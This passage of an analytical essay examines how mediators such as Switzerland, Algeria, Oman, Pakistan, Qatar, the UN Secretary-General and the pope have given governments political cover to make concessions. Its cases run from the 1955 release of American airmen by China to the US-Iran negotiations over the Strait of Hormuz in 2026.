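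The coordinates made both accounts possible, and each government could defend the agreement at home without admitting a loss. But Lukashevich used the vague wording to narrow Russia's obligations. He said that Georgia would not see Russian data if Moscow restricted it, and that neither government had to keep the seals working inside Abkhazia and South Ossetia, because those "states" had not signed. The treaty does require both governments to fit seals and use trackers, but the authorities who controlled the road between the terminals had promised nothing, much as Castro had no part in Khrushchev's promise to let the UN inspect Cuba.

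Alexseev argues that Moscow was using trade rules to build a case for the two regions' sovereignty. If so, the Swiss text gave Russia new material for its side of the dispute as well as a respectable way to concede.

### Why they signed in November 2011

Russia had until December, when trade ministers were due to meet in Geneva. They approved its WTO membership at that meeting. Georgia was the last serious obstacle, which made its veto more valuable but also meant that it alone would be blamed if Russia's bid failed.

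These pressures explain why both governments wanted a deal that autumn, but not why it took such an unusual form. Russia had wanted to join for 18 years without letting Georgia monitor its trade with the two regions, and Georgia had wanted customs officers at the crossings. The Swiss proposal let Russia accept monitoring by someone other than Georgia. This is reasonable evidence that the mediation mattered, though the two governments might have found the same formula themselves, and neither has published its internal papers.

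### Whether the promises held

Georgia's concession became irreversible when Russia joined the WTO on 22 August 2012. The customs agreement came into force the same day, as its text required, so Russia's obligations began just as Georgia lost its means of enforcing them. This is a clear example of the commitment problem. Georgia could have asked for working terminals before it lifted its veto, though Russia might then have refused.

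Neither government hurried after that. The Georgian Dream party, which won power in Tbilisi in 2012, at first saw little merit in the agreement, according to GIP's *Russian-Georgian WTO Agreement* (2019). Trade recovered without monitors, and by 2017 about half of Georgia's wine exports were going to Russia, as the Carnegie Endowment (2017) reported. Switzerland had chosen SGS, a Geneva inspection company. Georgia signed its contract with SGS in December 2017, and Russia, which had repeatedly refused to sign, followed in May 2018, according to DFWatch.

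In February 2019 the FDFA announced that all the conditions for carrying out the agreement were in place, and the joint committee met for the first time. The FDFA's *First meeting of the Working Group on Unresolved Issues* (2019) describes the two sides' meeting in Bern three months later. They planned to meet again that September. GIP judged in August 2019 that Russia, with its WTO membership secure, had little reason to change the situation on the ground.

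Choosing locations for the company's posts brought back the question that the use of coordinates had avoided. In JAMnews' *Transit geopolitics in the Caucasus*, the analyst Ivliane Khaindrava says that the sides never agreed on the locations. Georgia opposed any customs control on the Abkhaz side because it would look like indirect recognition. Khaindrava also says that the agreement never came into force. In IDFI's *Negotiations between Georgia and Russian Federation about the World Trade Organization (WTO)*, Georgia's foreign ministry says that it came into force in August 2012, and the treaty's wording supports the ministry. Khaindrava is right in practice, since the monitoring did not start.

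Georgia could have gone to arbitration but seems not to have tried. A tribunal might have had to rule on the border questions that both governments had deliberately avoided. In May 2026 Abkhazia's foreign minister, Oleg Bartsits, dismissed the 2011 arrangements as "largely declaratory" in Alpha News' *Resuming rail links through Abkhazia runs into political complications* (2026).

### Algeria's declaration of 1981

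Algeria, the mediator in the Iran hostage crisis, issued the main agreement in its own name. Iran waited until the eve of the American election in November 1980 to negotiate through Algeria, according to ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), an oral history by the American government lawyer Mark Feldman. On 19 January 1981 Algeria published the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, in which it stated that it had received "formal adherences" from both governments and declared that they had made "interdependent commitments". This declaration and a second one, on the settlement of claims, became known as the Algiers Accords.

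The declaration also places the commitments within four points that Iran's parliament had set out in November 1980. Iran's leaders could therefore tell their public that the Americans were meeting conditions set in Tehran.

The commitments were between the United States and Iran, as American officials said within days, and each government could hold the other to them. This form mainly changed whom each government appeared to be dealing with, since Algeria had received both sides' consent and announced the result.

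Enforcement relied on money held by central banks and on a tribunal, not on Algeria's power over either country. Iran's unfrozen assets went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which could release them only after Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Another $1 billion of Iranian money went into a security account to pay American claimants, and Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. A treaty notice from the Dutch government (1981) records that Iran and the United States chose the Dutch central bank to hold this account. A tribunal in The Hague with American, Iranian and neutral judges issued binding awards.

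Buzard and Horne doubted that a mediator with the power of an escrow agent would often exist. Algeria came close to being one, but it was dealing with money, which a bank can hold until both sides have done what they agreed to do, unlike a customs post or a strip of coast.

Algeria also used its standing as the recipient of the promises. On 21 January 1981, the day after the hostages went free, remarks at a State Department briefing raised doubts about whether President Reagan's new administration would honour the agreements. Algeria's foreign ministry asked what the remarks meant. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1981) gave the embassy an official statement to hand over the next day. The administration carried out the agreements. The journalist Reese Erlich recounts that when former hostages later tried to sue Iran, the State Department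 opposed them because the Accords barred such claims, and the courts agreed.

The American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs was not backed by money. Erlich argues that American sanctions have violated it. By 2026 the two countries were at war.

### Matching documents on grain, 2022

Ukraine and Russia went further in July 2022 by avoiding signing the same document. Russia's navy had closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports after the invasion that February, trapping millions of tonnes of grain. In Istanbul on 22 July, Ukraine signed an agreement with Turkey and the United Nations, and Russia signed a matching one with them. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had said beforehand that Ukraine would sign nothing with Russia and would take on obligations only to Turkey and the UN.

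The documents let merchant ships use three Ukrainian ports and barred attacks on those ships and the port facilities. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors would check the ships near Istanbul, partly to assure Russia that the ships carried no weapons. The arrangement lasted 120 days and renewed automatically unless a party objected. It had no tribunal and no deposit that a violator would forfeit. On the same day, the UN signed a separate memorandum with Russia, promising to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets.

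Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the next day. The UN condemned the strike but could not penalise Russia, and the first ship left on 1 August anyway. Turkey had more influence. Russia suspended its part in the deal on 29 October, after a drone attack on its fleet at Sevastopol, but Turkey, the UN and Ukraine kept ships moving. Russia returned four days later, after calls between the Turkish and Russian presidents, and said that Ukraine had given written guarantees not to use the shipping corridor for attacks. Russia would have found it awkward to stop ships that Turkey was helping to run, since it needed Turkey's goodwill for trade and other matters.

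On 17 July 2023 Russia refused to extend the Black Sea grain deal, under which Ukraine had exported almost 33 million tonnes of food. Russia complained that its own exports still faced obstacles, despite a separate memorandum in which the UN had promised to help remove them. The UN could lobby for Russian fertiliser, but it could not order Western banks and insurers to handle it. Its promise had therefore given Russia a grievance that neither Ukraine nor Turkey could settle.

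The matching documents that Russia and Ukraine signed with Turkey and the UN gave both governments the political cover they wanted. Ukraine signed nothing with its invader, and Russia eased a blockade without conceding to Ukraine. But the documents did little to make the concession last, because Russia's promise had an expiry date and Russia could leave without breaking it. Algeria's arrangement lasted longer because banks held the money and judges could award it.

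### Swiss neutrality since 2022

Turkey could take this role partly because it had not joined the Western sanctions on Russia. Switzerland had adopted the European Union's sanctions within days of the invasion. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying the country was no longer neutral.

Moscow did not apply that objection consistently. The Swiss foreign ministry still listed the mandates between Russia and Georgia in May 2025, and its 2026 account of its good offices lists Georgia among the places where it is supporting dialogue. A government may reject Switzerland for a new task but keep using it for an old one that suits both sides.

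Swiss critics of the mandate in Iran complain instead that Switzerland has been too reluctant to impose sanctions. In Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026), the Social Democratic senator Franziska Roth says that Switzerland declined to adopt some EU sanctions on Iran because it wanted to protect its position there, and that it should give up the mandate. Roland Rino Büchel of the Swiss People's Party wants to keep the mandate but thinks people exaggerate its importance, because most of the work is consular.

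Demand for protecting powers has also fallen. Switzerland held 219 mandates during the Second World War and eight in February 2026. Its mandates to represent Iran and Saudi Arabia in each other's capitals ended in 2023, the year the two countries restored relations in a deal that China brokered.

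## Case history: Oman and the mediators between the United States and Iran, to 2026

Switzerland carries messages between Washington and Tehran, but since 2012 the two governments have more often gone to Oman when they wanted to negotiate. Oman is a small monarchy across from Iran on the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow way out of the Persian Gulf. It arranged the contacts that led to the nuclear deal of 2015, and it was still mediating in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Pakistan and Qatar then took the leading role.

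### Why both sides accept Oman

Oman has long-standing ties to both countries. In the 1970s the shah of Iran sent troops to help Sultan Qaboos defeat a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and Oman stayed on good terms with Tehran after the 1979 revolution overthrew him. Unlike most of the Gulf's Arab monarchies, Oman does not regard Iran as a threat, and it stayed out of the Saudi-led war against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Oman has also let American forces use its bases since 1980.

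The American and Iranian governments learned that the Omanis were reliable by working with them on small matters. In 2009 Iran arrested three American hikers near the Iraqi border. Oman helped arrange their bail and flew them out in 2010 and 2011. Neither government risked much, and each could see whether the Omanis passed on messages accurately and kept them secret.

Oman has little power to threaten or reward either side. It also needs calm in the Strait of Hormuz, so Tehran has reason to discount its warnings, as it would discount warnings from the mediator in Kydd's model who cares only about peace. Chernomyrdin could frighten Milošević by withdrawing Russia's support, but Iran never relied on Oman for protection.

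### Secret meetings in Muscat, 2012 and 2013

In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, flew to Muscat, Oman's capital, and met Iranian diplomats in secret. A more senior team under William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, followed in March 2013. The United States had previously insisted that Iran stop uranium enrichment, which produces fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. Burns indicated that the United States might accept some enrichment under strict limits.

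The talks moved faster after Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on easing sanctions, became Iran's president in August 2013. That November, Iran and six world powers reached an interim agreement in Geneva. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and received limited relief from sanctions. The full nuclear deal followed in July 2015.

Oman's main contribution was secrecy. If President Barack Obama had publicly offered to discuss enrichment, he would have had to defend the idea to Congress and Israel before he knew whether Iran was interested. The Muscat meetings became public only when the interim agreement did, and by then he had a result to defend. The concessions went into an agreement between Iran and six powers, and neither government made them to Oman.

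Oman gave Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, some cover for agreeing to talk. In June 2015 he told Iranian officials that a respected figure from the region, whom commentators took to be Sultan Qaboos, had brought him an American request for negotiations. In this account, Iran was responding to a neighbour rather than giving way to sanctions. The sanctions on Iran's oil and Rouhani's election still explain the timing of the talks better than Oman's invitation does. The nuclear deal lasted until President Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018, which no Omani mediator could have prevented.

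### Two descriptions of the same talks, 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Khamenei to propose new negotiations, with a 60-day deadline. In April he announced that the two countries would hold direct talks, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called them indirect. When the delegations met in Muscat on 12 April, they sat in separate rooms and Omani officials carried messages between them. The two chief negotiators then spoke briefly in person, which allowed each government to defend its own description of the talks.

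Khamenei at first rejected Trump's approach. He reportedly changed his mind after advisers warned him that war and economic crisis could bring down the government. Iran therefore agreed to negotiate because of American pressure, and holding the talks in separate rooms made that decision look less like obedience.

Oman could do less about the substance of the talks. At the end of May its foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, took elements of an American proposal to Tehran, where everyone knew the Americans had written them. Khamenei publicly rejected the proposal a few days later because it would have ended enrichment in Iran. An Omani text with the same terms would probably have failed too, since Iranian leaders had called enrichment a national right for two decades.

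On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, two days before the next meeting in Muscat. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended the talks.

### The Houthi ceasefire of May 2025

During the nuclear talks, Oman also brokered a ceasefire between the United States and the Houthis. The Houthis had been attacking ships in the Red Sea since late 2023, in what they called support for the Palestinians in Gaza. The United States began bombing them heavily on 15 March 2025.

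Trump announced the end of the campaign on 6 May, before Oman did. He said the Houthis did not want to fight any more and had "capitulated". Al-Busaidi then published a more even-handed version, in which neither side would attack the other and American ships would be safe in the Red Sea. The Houthis' chief negotiator, Mohammed Abdulsalam, said the United States had backed down.

Both claims had some basis. The Houthis stopped firing at American ships, and the United States stopped bombing the Houthis without getting them to end attacks on Israel or other countries' ships. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two Greek-operated cargo ships, and the United States did not resume bombing.

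Trump's boast did not end the ceasefire, although the theory suggests that a coercer who claims victory endangers the mediator's work. The Houthis control the press in their territory, and few of their supporters would have believed Trump over them. They also only had to hold their fire, which American officers could observe, and either side could start shooting again the same day. A boast is more dangerous when the target still has to sign something, hand something over or make a public statement.

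### A war and a change of mediators

The United States and Iran resumed negotiations in February 2026, with Oman again mediating. On 28 February American and Israeli forces attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. They also killed Ali Larijani, a senior official who had taken part in the negotiations. According to Shabiba's *وزير الخارجية* (2026), an Omani news report, al-Busaidi maintained in October that an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme had been within both sides' reach. As a mediator, he had an obvious interest in saying so. The February attack was the second in nine months to interrupt talks that Oman was mediating, and Iranian officials had good reason to doubt that negotiating would protect them.

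The war also damaged Oman's position. Oman condemned the American and Israeli bombing as immoral and illegal, yet Iranian drones began hitting Omani territory in March. Pakistan, which has a long border with Iran and close relations with both Iran and Saudi Arabia, arranged a two-week ceasefire in early April. Iran rejected a Pakistani draft for a 45-day truce and answered with its own ten-point plan.

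On 11 and 12 April the US vice president, JD Vance, led a delegation of about 300 to Islamabad for talks with Iran. Pakistan moderated the talks, which failed, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. Qatar, which hosts American forces and is in regular contact with Tehran, joined Pakistan as a leading mediator. By 24 June, Oman's own state news agency was describing the negotiations as "Qatari-Pakistani mediation" (*H M Sultan Haitham, Qatari PM review US-Iran negotiations*, published by Tridwip, 2026).

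### Five answers on the June memorandum

Reuters' *US, Iran inch closer to deal, timing remains unclear* (2026) reported that American and Pakistani leaders predicted on 14 June that a framework agreement would be signed that day. The two governments signed it electronically a day later. On 17 June Trump signed the document during a dinner at Versailles and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran, so neither president had to appear beside the other.

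Iran and the United States were coercing each other, Iran by choking off shipping in the strait and the United States by blockading Iranian ports. Both made concessions, which appear in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

| When | Iran | The United States |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days; leave its nuclear programme as it is | Begin lifting the blockade; allow Iran to export oil; impose no new sanctions and send no more forces |
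| Within 30 days | Clear mines and restore shipping through the strait | End the blockade completely |
| Under a final deal | Dispose of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under international inspection | End all sanctions on an agreed schedule; pull its forces back from Iran's vicinity; help to organise at least $300 billion for reconstruction |

Iran also reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to make frozen Iranian funds available. Iran's immediate concessions were mostly reversible, since it could close the strait again. Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) noted that the text put off many of the hardest questions, including how to wind down the nuclear programme.

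The two governments addressed these promises to each other. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, also signed the document, which was named after Pakistan's capital, but Pakistan receives no promise and takes on no duty in any of the 14 points. Iran did, however, undertake to discuss the future administration of the strait with Oman, in line with the "sovereign rights" of the coastal states. Iran could therefore make any lasting concession on shipping in an agreement with its neighbour, even though the United States had demanded the concession.

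The two publics heard different accounts of the bargain. Xinhua's *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026) reports that American officials disclosed the text on condition of anonymity after days of secrecy. In Axios' *READ* (2026), a transcript of an official's reading, the United States comes first in most clauses, whereas Iran comes first in NPR's copy. This was probably routine, since governments often put themselves first in their own copies of an agreement. The larger difference was over the uranium. The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that the memorandum committed Iran to "destroying the nuclear dust", but the text required only a method that both sides had still to agree. Iran's foreign ministry said that, in the clause on the strait, Iran had accepted responsibility for managing ship traffic in consultation with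 Oman.

Economic pressure explains the timing at least as well as Pakistan's mediation does. Iran had been under blockade for about two months. The closure of the strait had pushed oil as high as $120 a barrel, and American voters were unhappy about fuel prices with congressional elections five months away. The memorandum also offered Iran immediate oil revenue and much larger rewards later, which Pezeshkian could present as a good bargain without a mediator's help. Pakistan's clearest contribution was bringing the two sides together and keeping drafts moving between them.

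The concessions lasted less than three weeks. On 21 June Vance and Iranian officials met Pakistani and Qatari mediators at Bürgenstock, a Swiss resort above Lake Lucerne. The mediators, rather than the two governments, announced the results the next day. Xinhua's *Oman, Iran stress de-escalation, maritime security amid ongoing diplomatic efforts* (2026) lists a 60-day roadmap towards a final deal, a mechanism to protect commercial ships in the strait, and another to end the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement allied with Iran. Neither government had to describe what it had given up. The teams met at Bürgenstock again on 28 June, but by 8 July American and Iranian forces were fighting.

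### An admission made public

The fighting resumed over a shipping lane. Before the memorandum, Oman had joined the United States and its Gulf allies in opening a southern channel near the Omani coast so that ships could avoid Iranian waters. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran Saturday deadline to publicly renounce Hormuz attacks* (2026) reported that Iran was furious because the channel weakened its bargaining position. Iran was supposed to settle the strait's future with Oman, which was now also a party to the dispute over it.

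On 7 July Iran attacked three commercial ships in or near the strait. The United States bombed Iran that day and the next, and Iran fired missiles and drones at American facilities in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Jordan, according to Xinhua's *美官员称伊朗私下就近期袭击商船认错* (2026). Trump declared the ceasefire over. The fighting eased on 9 July, and the two sides made contact again.

The United States and Iran described that contact very differently. On Friday, senior American officials told reporters at a briefing that the Iranians had come back and said, "We screwed up. We made a mistake. Let's keep talking." Oman Observer's *Mediators urge US-Iran calm* (2026) reported that Trump also said the United States had agreed to an Iranian request for more talks. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, denied that Iran had asked for negotiations and said it had only accepted a request from the Qatari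 mediators to discuss the matter.

Baghaei was using Qatar for the same kind of cover that Thant had given Khrushchev, so that Iran could return to talks as a favour to a mediator. The American account, published the same day, described Iran's return as an apology to the United States.

Officials in Washington also wanted Iran to make the admission itself. They demanded a statement after Araghchi's meeting with al-Busaidi in Muscat on Saturday 11 July. The statement had to declare every channel in the strait open and toll-free, promise that Iran would stop shooting at ships, and acknowledge, at least implicitly, that Iran had been wrong. One official warned that otherwise it was "not gonna be a great day for them".

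Washington had a legitimate reason to want part of this in public. A private assurance would not have reopened the strait, because shipowners and insurers cannot rely on a promise they have not heard. But Iran could have made a promise to Oman about its future conduct, and al-Busaidi could have announced it. An admission of guilt would not have helped ships' captains, and no mediator could make one on Iran's behalf.

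The briefing also removed a second kind of cover, which would have let both governments treat the attacks as something other than Iranian policy. According to RFE/RL's *US Says Iran Acknowledged 'Mistake' In Strait Attacks Ahead Of Oman Talks*, the Iranians had privately blamed an "errant" faction of hardliners who wanted to derail the negotiations. The American officials revealed this excuse and then disputed it, saying that Iran had been surprised by how many ships were using the Omani lane. Iran International (2026) reported that the US ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, said "I don't buy it" on Sunday about the idea that junior officers had gone rogue.

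Inside Iran, the hardliners whom the negotiators had reportedly blamed were also the people most likely to punish them. Many belonged to or supported the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that had been attacking the ships. After the Americans repeated the accusation to reporters, any conciliatory statement by Araghchi would have seemed to confirm that he had apologised to Washington and denounced his own side's forces. Because their critics were armed, Iranian officials faced a more severe version of the problem that Quek and Koo found with American boasting in China.

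Oman announced only that it and Iran would continue to discuss the strait "at the technical and political levels", which was not the kind of statement Washington wanted. The same day Iran hit a container ship, which caught fire and lost a crew member. The United States struck about 140 targets, and on Sunday Iran attacked several neighbouring countries, including Qatar and Oman. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran reports new attacks on military targets on its largest island* (2026) reports that Oman summoned the Iranian ambassador for the first time since the war began. Iran's parliamentary speaker and leading negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, wrote that the era of one-sided deals was over. By 13 July Trump was reinstating the blockade and promising to charge ships for safe passage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says US will blockade Iran in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

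The crisis had started three days before the briefing, with the attacks on shipping, so the briefing did not cause it. What the Iranians said in private is also uncertain. The only evidence for the admission comes from American officials, and PortNews' *US officials say Iran blamed internal elements for Hormuz tanker attacks* (2026) noted that Tehran had not confirmed the explanation. Iranian commanders may also have decided to attack the container ship before they heard about the briefing, or regardless of it.

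The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. Baghaei's statement shows that Iran wanted to present its return to talks as a response to Qatar, and the American officials contradicted him while the talks were still being arranged. If Araghchi had been willing to make a promise about shipping in Muscat, the officials had made it harder for him to do so. Kennedy, by comparison, had kept quiet about who drafted Thant's appeal.

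Public claims of this kind had done no visible harm in the Houthi ceasefire. Trump claimed victory over the Houthis after their part of the bargain was settled, whereas in July 2026, just before the meeting at which they wanted Iran to concede, American officials claimed that it had made an admission.

### Oman's agreement and Qatar's draft

The 60-day deadline for a final deal passed in mid-August without an agreement. Vujanovic's *Behind the denials* (2026) had reported on 4 August that the two governments were giving conflicting accounts of the negotiations and had held no direct talks since Bürgenstock. Indirect talks resumed in September around the UN General Assembly, the first in months according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026), but they did not end the impasse.

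Oman had been working on the agreement that the June memorandum called for. On 18 August Oman and Iran said they were close to a deal to reopen the strait. That day Trump wrote that he had no talks planned with Iran and that the blockade remained "in full force and effect", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. has no talks planned with Iran* (2026).

Oman and Iran reached an agreement that gave Tehran a respectable way to yield. Iran could reopen the strait under an arrangement with a neighbour that shares its waters, without appearing to follow an American order. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) reports that Washington does not accept the agreement. Washington probably objects to the terms. Since July American officials had insisted on open channels and no tolls, while Iran had claimed sole control of the strait and the right to charge ships. By early December Iran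 was still demanding that ships use a designated route and coordinate their passage with its armed forces. A mediator's involvement can make it easier for a state to concede, but it cannot make terms like these acceptable to a government that objects to their content.

In November Qatar gave both sides a draft interim agreement, with the steps ordered in a way meant to deal with mistrust. The United States would lift the blockade and unfreeze some Iranian assets. In exchange, Iran would let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, into its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under its agreement with Oman, and negotiations on the nuclear programme would follow. The Associated Press, as summarised by Xinhua, reported that Iran was studying the draft and the White House had not commented.

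The draft could also give Trump cover. Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and the blockade before the two sides meet. American officials say they "won't pay a price just to get a meeting", as Ravid (2026) puts it in *Scoop*. If Trump ended the blockade as the first step of a Qatari plan, he could say he was answering Qatar and getting inspections in return. But he would still be giving up his main means of pressure before Iran had reopened the strait. Iran, which has twice been attacked during negotiations, has at least as much reason to fear moving first.

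Iran has several governments it could concede to. Pakistan and Qatar have offered to mediate, Egypt has helped, and Oman has an agreement ready. If Iran lacked only political cover, one of them should have been able to supply it. The disagreement over who controls the strait and each side's fear of moving first explain the deadlock better. The lack of cover was a serious problem in July, when a conciliatory sentence from Araghchi might have slowed the fighting, but that sentence would not have settled who could charge tolls or inspect uranium.

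Having several intermediaries has also created a difficulty, because they talk to different parts of Iran's leadership. Qatar talks mostly to Iran's civilian leaders and to Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, who is close to the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The United Arab Emirates has built a separate channel to the Guard Corps and its commander, Ahmad Vahidi. Direct talks between American officials and the Guard Corps would at least involve the men who could denounce a concession or fire on another ship. Ravid reports that the Emiratis have proposed such talks several times since August, and that the Trump administration decided against them.

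Qatar delivered a letter from Vance to Rezaei about resuming negotiations. Several weeks later, on 3 December, Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House to make sure that both were giving Tehran the same message. Coordinating the message makes misunderstandings less likely, but it also makes the mediators more like messengers, and a state that concedes through a messenger is still seen as conceding to its opponent.

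Qatar's foreign ministry said on 1 December that it still hoped for a breakthrough, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). Three days later Trump telephoned the emir of Qatar, and Sharif, visiting Tehran, invited the United States and Iran back to Islamabad. Araghchi told reporters that Iran's neighbours wanted to help end the conflict but that Iran would decide according to its national interests. The two governments have no direct talks planned, and Trump has said he will not decide his next steps before the new year.

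## Case history: concessions to a UN Secretary-General or a pope, 1955 to 1998

Iran shares a strait with Oman and a border with Pakistan, so it has practical reasons to oblige them. A UN Secretary-General has no territory, army or treasury to bargain with, and a pope has very little. They can bring little to a settlement besides their standing, although other governments may make threats in the background.

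| | China, 1955 | Argentina, 1984 | Iraq, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it concede? | Eleven captured American airmen | Its claim to three islands | Access for inspectors to eight presidential sites |
| To whom? | Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, in a private message | Chile, in a treaty signed at the Vatican | Secretary-General Kofi Annan |
| What did the public hear? | China freed the men under its own legal procedure | Voters could approve a settlement reached through the pope | Diplomacy had succeeded, not American threats |
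| What else explains the timing? | Talks with the United States opened the next day | The military government had fallen | American and British forces were ready to bomb |
| Did it hold? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Hammarskjöld leaves the resolution behind

In November 1954 a Chinese military tribunal convicted 13 Americans of spying. Eleven were airmen captured during the Korean War while flying for the UN Command. The other two, John Downey and Richard Fecteau, worked for the CIA. The United States asked the UN General Assembly to condemn China over the airmen's case. China had no seat there and had fought UN forces in Korea. Indonesia's delegate warned at the United Nations' *509th Plenary Meeting* (1954) that national feeling might not allow "loss of face on either side".

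Hammarskjöld had the same worry. In an aide-mémoire among the papers titled *Peking story (American prisoners in China)*, he recalled telling American diplomats that "negotiation and condemnation seemed to me to be contradictory". He asked them to tone down the condemnation, but on 10 December the Assembly condemned China and asked him to obtain the men's release.

Hammarskjöld had thought of sending an eminent Swiss, but doubted that anyone suitable would carry enough weight with Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister. He had already decided that he would have to "crash the gate" by asking Zhou for a personal meeting. British ministers suggested sounding Zhou out first. Hammarskjöld refused, because Zhou was more likely to turn down an indirect approach, which would make a direct one impossible.

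Minutes after the General Assembly vote, Hammarskjöld cabled Zhou Enlai. According to the United Nations history of his term, he based his request on his own responsibilities under the UN Charter rather than on the resolution. He never sent the resolution to Beijing. *Can the UN Secretary-General Say "No"* (Vinuales, 2006) examines this method, known as the "Peking formula". The formula let Zhou receive the Secretary-General without accepting the Assembly's right to judge China.

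Zhou agreed to the visit six days later. He had some independent evidence of what Hammarskjöld was doing. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai and Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin* (1955) record that on 4 January Yudin brought Zhou a telegram between Hammarskjöld and a senior UN colleague, and told him that Hammarskjöld was acting on his own view of his office.

The United States had to let its own resolution fade from attention. Hammarskjöld had explained his plan to the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, before the Assembly debated the airmen, to give Washington a chance to object. Lodge praised it so warmly that Hammarskjöld thought the Americans could no longer back out.

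### Why China released the airmen in July

Hammarskjöld held long talks with Zhou in Beijing in January 1955 but went home without the airmen. *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (Xia 2021) says the talks were "to no avail". Hammarskjöld saw them differently. In Lodge's *Telegram From the Representative at the United Nations*, he says Zhou had indicated that he decided in January to settle the matter. Zhou blamed the delay on American flights over China and on an incident involving a plane bound for the Bandung conference in April. Zhou had reason to tell a useful contact that the visit had worked, so his account is weak evidence that it did.

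China freed the airmen on 31 July. Zhou told Hammarskjöld that his government was freeing them to maintain their friendship and not because of the UN resolution, according to a summary printed with Johnson's *Telegram From Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson to the Department of State* (1955). Hammarskjöld had turned 50 two days earlier, and a story later spread that the release was a birthday present.

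The Chinese foreign ministry gave another reason for the release to its own negotiators, who were about to open talks with the United States in Geneva. The Wilson Center's *Instructions on the Sino-American Ambassadorial Level Talks at Geneva* (1955) says that announcing the release would "liquidate any US pretexts" and prepare the way for talks between foreign ministers. The published text doesn't mention Hammarskjöld or the United Nations.

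Officials also timed the release to fit the Geneva talks. *Cable from Dong Yueqian to Zhang Wentian* (1955) reports that a vice foreign minister thought 30 July was too early for an announcement due on 1 August and preferred 31 July. The ministry told its ambassador, Wang Bingnan, to try to speak first. He did, and said he hoped the release would help the talks. His American counterpart, Ambassador Johnson, complained in *Telegram 240 from Geneva* that the Chinese had "spectacularly grabbed propaganda ball" and that the world would forget why they had held the men.

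The talks therefore explain the date of the release better than friendship does, though Hammarskjöld may still have made the release easier. As late as 26 July, the ministry told Wang not to discuss American military personnel and to say that the issue needed "special treatment", according to the Wilson Center's *Additional Instructions Regarding the Sino-American Ambassadorial Talks at Geneva* (1955). The ministry gave no reason, but it may have been keeping the airmen for Hammarskjöld's channel. That would have suited Beijing, because a favour to a friend would not look like an exchange, and Xia describes how Beijing did not want to exchange convicted Americans for Chinese students whom the United States had stopped from leaving.

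Zhou defended this version when American officials gave the UN credit. *Telegram 112 from USUN* (Wadsworth, 1955) reports that he wrote to Hammarskjöld on 4 August that the release had "nothing to do whatsoever" with the resolution. In the same letter he asked Hammarskjöld to persuade the Americans to respond with deeds. *Telegram 335 from Geneva* (Office of the Historian) reports that Hammarskjöld told Wang, who delivered the letter, that he would not act as a go-between in the Geneva talks. The American statements annoyed Zhou but could not undo the concession, because the airmen had already left.

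Downey and Fecteau stayed in prison, although Hammarskjöld had raised their cases with Zhou too. China released Fecteau in 1971 and Downey in 1973, when its relations with Washington were improving. Zhou's friendship with Hammarskjöld was apparently enough reason to free prisoners only if China already wanted to free them.

### Islands that Argentina had lost in arbitration

Chile and Argentina both claimed Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the tip of South America. Chile held them. In 1971 the two governments agreed to binding arbitration by five judges from the International Court of Justice, with the British Crown formally issuing the award. In 1977 the judges gave all three islands to Chile. Argentina's military government declared the award void in January 1978.

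The sea around the islands mattered more than the land. Coastal states were beginning to claim waters out to 200 nautical miles, and the islands could have extended Chile's rights into the Atlantic, which Argentina considered its own.

Courts are generally better than mediators at getting states to concede, but here the ruling brought the two countries closer to war. A leader can use a ruling as an excuse for conceding only if the leader intends to obey it. The generals governing Argentina had not been in power when the country agreed to arbitration, and they believed they could take the islands by force.

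In December 1978 Argentina and Chile sent warships to the area. Pope John Paul II wrote to both presidents on 11 December, urging a peaceful solution. According to MIT's *Cascon Case CAR*, Chile accepted his mediation on 21 December and Argentina accepted the next day, when its forces had been due to invade. In January 1979 both governments promised to settle the dispute peacefully and withdraw their forces to earlier positions.

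The pope gave the generals a way to call off the invasion without seeming to yield to Chile. Most Argentines were Catholic, and the generals claimed to be defending Christian civilisation, so they had little reason to be ashamed of listening to him. His appeal may not have been decisive, because stormy seas had also disrupted the operation and the Argentine leadership was divided about the war.

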